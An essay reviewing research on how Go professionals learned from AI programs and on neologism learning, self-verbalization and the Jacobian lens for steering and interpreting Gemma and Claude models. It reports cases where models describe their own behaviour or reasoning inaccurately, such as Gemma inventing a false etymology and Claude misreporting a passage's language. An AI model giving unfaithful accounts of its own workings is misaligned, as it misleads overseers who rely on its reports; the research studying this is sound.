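The grandmasters spent an hour with AlphaZero's ideas, but professional Go players have spent years with programs far stronger than they are. Go is a board game in which two players surround territory with black and white stones. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would play that move.

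Go players improved once they could study with such programs at home. *Computers and chess masters*, a review, describes a study by Choi and colleagues in which the quality of professionals' moves stayed about level until a free program came out in early 2017. Move quality then rose by two percentage points in less than two years, and younger players gained the most. In a second study, Shin and colleagues found that Korean players who had no access to the new programs during military service did not improve significantly, while their peers did. This difference is good evidence that the programs caused the improvement, though soldiers may have had less time for Go of any kind.

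Players may make better moves because they have learned new concepts or because they have memorised a program's moves. A player who has memorised a program's replies to a common opening will play that opening better without understanding the replies. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that people's moves have matched those of a program like AlphaGo's successor much more often since 2017, as one would expect if players were copying.

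In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin and colleagues (2023) examined over 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. After strong programs arrived, players made more moves that nobody had played in the same situation, and these new moves were good more often than before. Shin and colleagues take this to mean that the programs helped players devise strategies of their own. But players may have memorised some of the new moves from a program. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to exclude the moves that programs recommend and check whether the remaining new moves also got better.

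*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) finds a smaller change. Beheim analysed 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024, mostly by comparing the first two moves. For each year, he measured how much the mix of openings differed from the year before. The difference jumped in 2018, then fell back to its level before AlphaGo. He also mapped the first 50 moves of a sample of games and found that no new family of openings had appeared. Far more variety had appeared in the 1930s, when young professionals in Japan experimented with radically new openings.

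Players may have kept their new openings even though the yearly difference returned to its old level. If everyone switched to a new opening in 2018 and then stayed with it, the difference would also jump once and fall back. The lack of new families is better evidence that the change was modest. But a concept might affect how players choose among familiar openings, or how they play the middle of the game, which Beheim's comparison of openings would largely miss.

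Beheim also gives an example of how a whole profession can change its play without learning a new concept. Professionals had been playing a particular eighth move more and more often, with respectable results, but they stopped playing it soon after Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the century, criticised it in 1996. Some may have understood his objection, and others may simply have trusted him. Players today have at least as much reason to trust a program that always beats them.

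For a community to share a concept, players also have to pass it on to one another. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* tested this with a planning puzzle in which each person saw the previous player's solution. People who came straight after an algorithm did better, but the benefit soon faded down the chain. The participants were not experts and had no teachers. A Go professional can explain a move to a student, but she has little to explain if she knows only that the program recommends it.

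A direct test of whether Go players understand a move that programs made popular would use positions that appear in no published game. The move would be right in half of them. The other half would look much the same, but a change elsewhere on the board would make the move a mistake. Players who had only copied the move would play it in both halves, while those who had learned when it works would play it only in the first. Researchers could then check whether two professionals agreed on which positions suited the move.

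## Can new words carry concepts between people and language models?

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts had solutions but no words for the ideas behind them. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people and AI systems need such words. They want new words for human concepts that a model should follow and for machine concepts that people want to understand. All three worked at Google DeepMind, and Kim also co-wrote the TCAV paper and the AlphaZero study.

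The idea goes back to *Beyond interpretability*, a lecture Kim gave in 2022 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. She called for a language that would let people learn from AI, and thought it could be useful without being perfect. The later paper reuses her drawing of two overlapping circles, one for people's concepts and one for machines' concepts. AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol would come from the part of the machines' circle outside ours.

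### Do we need new words?

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts. If so, understanding a model or getting it to do what we want is a problem of communication. When people lack a word for something they often need to mention, they usually coin one, so we should do the same with machines.

The studies of odd-one-out choices and tangrams support a mild version of the premise that models and people have different concepts. Models and people mostly agree about animals and vehicles, but differ over colours and unfamiliar shapes. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect the gap to widen as machines outperform people. But a program can win by calculating further with familiar concepts, so better performance doesn't imply a wider gap. They also say that the AlphaZero study showed the program's concepts to be "alien, but learnable", which is more than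 that study can show.

Treating understanding as communication is also debatable. Some researchers would rather work out exactly how a network computes its answers. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim reply that biologists have mapped every connection in a worm's nervous system and still don't understand the worm. This is a fair warning that detail may not bring understanding. But a user who gets short answers by typing a new word may have no idea why it works, so successful communication is better evidence of control than of understanding.

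In their account, a good word is neither too specific nor too general. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would almost never be useful, and "thing" fits so much that a listener learns very little from it. "Doomscroll" falls in between. They add that a new word discourages people from assuming that a machine's concept matches their own. In 2017, OpenAI found a single activation that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a "sentiment neuron". If it had been given an unfamiliar name, people might have been quicker to ask how it differed from sentiment.

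The opposing view is that existing words are enough because we can combine them. For example, pathologists learned to recognise a pattern that a machine had found, and its name, "tumour adipose feature", combines three existing words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim concede that any concept may be describable, but object that the description could be long. Without the word "house", people would have to describe one every time, and couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

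So the two sides disagree mostly about how much effort it takes to express a concept, and less about what language can express. Someone who uses a language model can save a long description and paste it in whenever she needs it, with almost no effort. However, she would probably give the saved text a short name so she could find it again, and that name would be, in a sense, a new word.

### Adding one word to a model

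Neologism learning puts a new word into a model as follows:

1. The researchers add a word to the model's vocabulary. Its embedding starts as a copy of the embedding of some unrelated word.
2. They use it in ordinary requests, such as "How do I get promoted?" followed by "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap.
3. For each request, they supply a preferred answer that shows the concept and a rejected one that doesn't, usually the model's normal answer.
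4. A computer adjusts the new word's embedding to make the preferred answers more likely, and leaves every other number in the model as it was.

The model therefore behaves exactly as before unless someone uses the word. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, train the embedding with a loss that has two parts. It uses the same *r*(*y*) as the training on television scripts, a measure of how much more likely training has made answer *y*:

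loss = −log σ(*r*(preferred) − *r*(rejected)) − log σ(*r*(preferred))

The printed formula has a plus sign where this kind of loss should have a minus, apparently a misprint. The first part of the loss shrinks as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The second shrinks only if the preferred answer becomes more likely than it was before training. Before training, both *r* values are 0 and the loss is 1.39. If *r* rises to 1 for the preferred answer and falls to −1 for the rejected one, the loss drops to 0.44. If the values are −1 and −3 instead, the gap between the answers is the same, but the loss is 1.44 because the preferred answer, like the rejected one, has become less likely.

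*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* includes three small experiments with this method on Gemma. In one, the researchers asked for answers of 400–600 or 600–1,000 words. The ordinary model never produced the right length on the test questions. When the researchers replaced "ensure" in "Ensure that the response is between…" with a trained new word, many more answers were the right length.

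Another new word stood for diversity. When Gemma has to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always says 5 or 7. If the right number is random, 100 of Gemma's guesses include it only about 20% of the time, whereas ten random guesses would include it 69% of the time. The researchers trained the word on varied answers that a stronger model had given to general questions. With this word, Gemma's guesses became much more varied, even though guessing numbers is quite unlike the training examples.

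The third experiment tried to convey a concept from the model to people. Gemma scored its own answers, and the researchers trained a new word on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Asked for an answer that was "extremely" this word, Gemma gave effusive replies that scored an average of 3.8 out of 5. Putting "not" before the word produced refusals, which averaged 3.2. The researchers give no average for ordinary answers, so the word may not have improved on them. Reading the scored answers could also have shown them that Gemma gives refusals low scores.

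### How well do the words work?

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested seven simple concepts, including flattery, wrong answers and frequent use of the word "like", on a version of Gemma with 4 billion parameters. A stronger model wrote the training answers. For each new word, the researchers measured how much it closed the gap between Gemma's normal answers and the training answers. Gemma's normal answers scored 1.6 out of 10 for flattery and the training answers scored 8.5, so a word that raised Gemma's score to 8.5 would close 100% of the gap.

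The new words closed 92% of the gap on average. Six of the seven closed between 95% and 105%, while the word for long answers closed only 36%. Five concepts from AxBench, a collection for testing ways to control models, gave similar results. For one of these, references to islands, an example answer about promotion describes feeling "surrounded by water with no way to get to the promotion mainland". On AxBench's scale from 0 to 2, the new words scored from 1.54 to 1.91, while English descriptions of the same concepts scored from 1.72 to 1.92.

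In all 12 cases, the researchers had produced the training answers with instructions in plain English, such as "Be as concise as possible." These tests show that a new word can replace a description, but not that it can express anything a description can't.

A further experiment by Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues comes closer to that. They trained three new words together, one for short answers, one for answers with many numbers, and one for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than a reference answer. People can't easily say what makes a text probable for Gemini. The researchers compared the new words with a prompt that contained five examples.

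| Request | Score with new words | Score with five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Numbers | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Probable | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Short and numbers | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Short and probable | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Numbers and probable | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| All three | 0.48 | 0.39 |

The new words did clearly better only when the request included "probable", and even then not always. The scores for combinations also overstate success, because each is a harmonic mean (a kind of average) of the success rates for the separate qualities rather than the share of answers that had all of them at once. In the last row, 39% of the answers were short, 47% had enough numbers and 67% were probable. If the three were unrelated, only about 12% of answers would have had all three.

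Words that Gemma learned in a single sentence pattern were less reliable in other sentences. On five of the simple concepts, they closed 101% of the gap in the original sentence, 75% in other wordings, and 52% when a request combined two of the words. Training with 16 patterns, some containing "not", raised the last two figures to 96% and 76%, which suggests that a word needs varied contexts if people are to use it freely.

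Larger models may not need the training. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues also defined new words by putting ten examples in the prompt. With this method, Gemma closed 46% of the gap, compared with 96% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 86% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An expert could therefore try to teach a strong model a new word in an ordinary conversation, though the word would last only while the examples stayed in the input.

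In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) compared new words to low-rank adaptation, a common method that trains a small set of extra numbers throughout a model. The new words did better with the same data and training settings. But those settings may have suited one method better than the other, so the comparison may not show each at its best.

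### Asking the model what the word means

A new word might only trigger a behaviour, or it might work more like a real word. The blog post *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* describes a test of this in which the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word, a method they call self-verbalization. Gemma had never seen a description of the word, only answers that followed it.

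One synonym for the word trained on single-sentence answers was "lack". The researchers took this for a failure, but then asked Gemma for "a lack answer" to various questions. Its average answer shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and its recipe for tiramisu ended "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The phrase also shortened Gemini 2.5 Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to four. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that means brevity to these models but not to people.

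They did not ask any people, though. Someone asked for "a lack answer" might well guess that something should be missing. "Lack" also closed only about 65% of the gap, while "statement", a more natural synonym that Gemma gave in a later test, closed 86%. The odd phrasing can't explain the whole effect, because asking for "a record answer" left the length unchanged.

The rest of Gemma's reply makes it hard to credit the model with insight. Before listing the synonyms, Gemma falsely claimed that the new word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". That explanation led to "lack", which fits the invented meaning fairly well and also worked.

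To get fuller descriptions, the researchers asked Gemma 12 questions, such as what kind of responses the new word describes. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash turn the answers into one instruction. Then they replaced the new word with this instruction and measured whether Gemma behaved the same way, a check they call plug-in evaluation. The table shows how much of the gap each version closed.

| Concept | New word | Full description | Best of the main synonyms |
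|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The full descriptions worked almost as well as the new words. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to learn what a model has picked up, but it also supports the view that new words are unnecessary, because the descriptions use only existing ones.

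### Are the descriptions faithful?

The description for wrong answers did better than the new word, but it seems to describe something else. It is an instruction for Gemma to reply with a random word from a list or a random string of characters, without complete sentences, whereas the training answers came from an instruction to be factually wrong or fatally flawed. A judge scoring wrongness would presumably give gibberish a high mark too, so a description of gibberish can pass.

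The check can also reject a correct description. "Lengthy" is a good synonym for a word trained on long answers, but it closed only 13% of the gap, and "detailed" made the answers slightly shorter. Gemma may be bad at writing longer answers on request.

Many of the synonyms appear to describe the word that the embedding started from. Four of the new words began as copies of "single". For one of them, trained on answers full of "like", Gemma generated the synonyms "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". The word for short answers began as a copy of "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. Training had changed the word's effect on Gemma's answers more than the synonyms Gemma gave for it. If the researchers trained each word again from several starting points, only the synonyms that stayed the same could come from the concept.

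Another difficulty is that Gemini may have worked out some concepts from Gemma's behaviour rather than from its descriptions. Most of the 12 questions included the request that triggers the behaviour, so Gemma tended to show the behaviour while describing it. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues suspect that this happened with "like", where Gemini may have noticed how often Gemma used the word. To measure the effect, they could give Gemini only Gemma's normal answers to requests with the new word. If the instruction Gemini then wrote worked just as well, Gemma's descriptions would have added nothing.

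Other evidence suggests that models can sometimes describe what training has taught them. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues cite work by Betley and colleagues in which models trained to make risky bets became more likely to describe their own behaviour with words like "risky". According to the blog post, nobody has yet established when this happens.

### What can a model put into words?

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked inside Anthropic's Claude models for the representations that they can report. Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words a set of activations makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text:

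word scores = softmax(*U* · norm(*J* · *h*))

Here *h* is the list of activations at one layer, and *J* is the average effect, over 1,000 prompts, of small changes in *h* on the last layer's activations. *U* is the part of the model that turns the last layer's activations into a score for each word. Norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Averaging separates the words the model could produce in many situations from those it is about to produce in this one. The lens gives every word a direction in the activations, much like a concept vector, but needs no labelled examples.

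To test the lens, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "soccer". When they swapped the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", Claude answered "Rugby". This result is partly built in, because they had chosen directions that affect the model's words. A stronger result is that swaps often worked on steps Claude never states. When Claude completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the lens showed "spider", and swapping this for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, the swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time.

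Most of what the model represents about a concept seems to lie outside this reportable part. Gurnee and colleagues split concept vectors into a part made from a few of the lens's directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. But when they repeated the experiment on naming a sport or other item using only the first part, the new item was among the five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% using only the remainder.

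A model can use information without being able to report it correctly. In one test, Claude read a passage in Spanish, and researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the part of its internal representations that it can report on. Claude then said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But when the researchers asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish.

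A new word's embedding might likewise change the style of an answer through activations that have little influence on how the model describes that style. This would explain how Gemma could follow the word for "like" so well but describe it so badly. It is only a possibility, because Gemma is a much smaller model than Claude and the two teams used different methods.

The lens is also limited to concepts that correspond to a single entry in the model's vocabulary, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words. It may miss concepts that have no word, or scatter them over many words, and these are the concepts that Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim most want to name.

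In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reports that he replicated the paper's core findings on another company's model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He thinks the lens only approximates the space a model uses for intermediate results, and expects it to miss some concepts and report others that aren't there. In the same commentary, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache cite earlier work by the Anthropic group in which a language model's account of how it had added two numbers had little to do with how it had reached the sum. They note that people, too, often invent explanations of their own behaviour.

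### Has any expert community adopted such a word?

None of these papers reports that experts such as doctors or chess players have adopted a word made by neologism learning. Most of the words so far stand for styles of answering, such as brevity or flattery, that experts already have good terms for.

The words are also hard to share. Unlike a term such as "ground-glass", an embedding trained for Gemma works only with Gemma. Adding it requires access to the model's internals, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't give to users of their main models.

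In Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues' experiments, Gemma could read the new word but not write it, because the researchers left the part of the model that produces words unchanged. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) shows that a model can do both. A small model that had learned embeddings for "wug" and "wugs" could produce them in suitable places, usually choosing the singular after "one" and the plural after "two", though the paper gives only a handful of examples. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) also trains the numbers for writing a word as well as those for reading it, but the word is only a training aid, and the researchers remove it before anyone uses the model.

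Experts would also have to learn the concept. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested Gemma's descriptions by giving them back to Gemma. They did not test whether a person who read a description could recognise new examples of the concept or tell them from lookalikes. The pathologists who learned the tumour adipose feature passed that kind of test.
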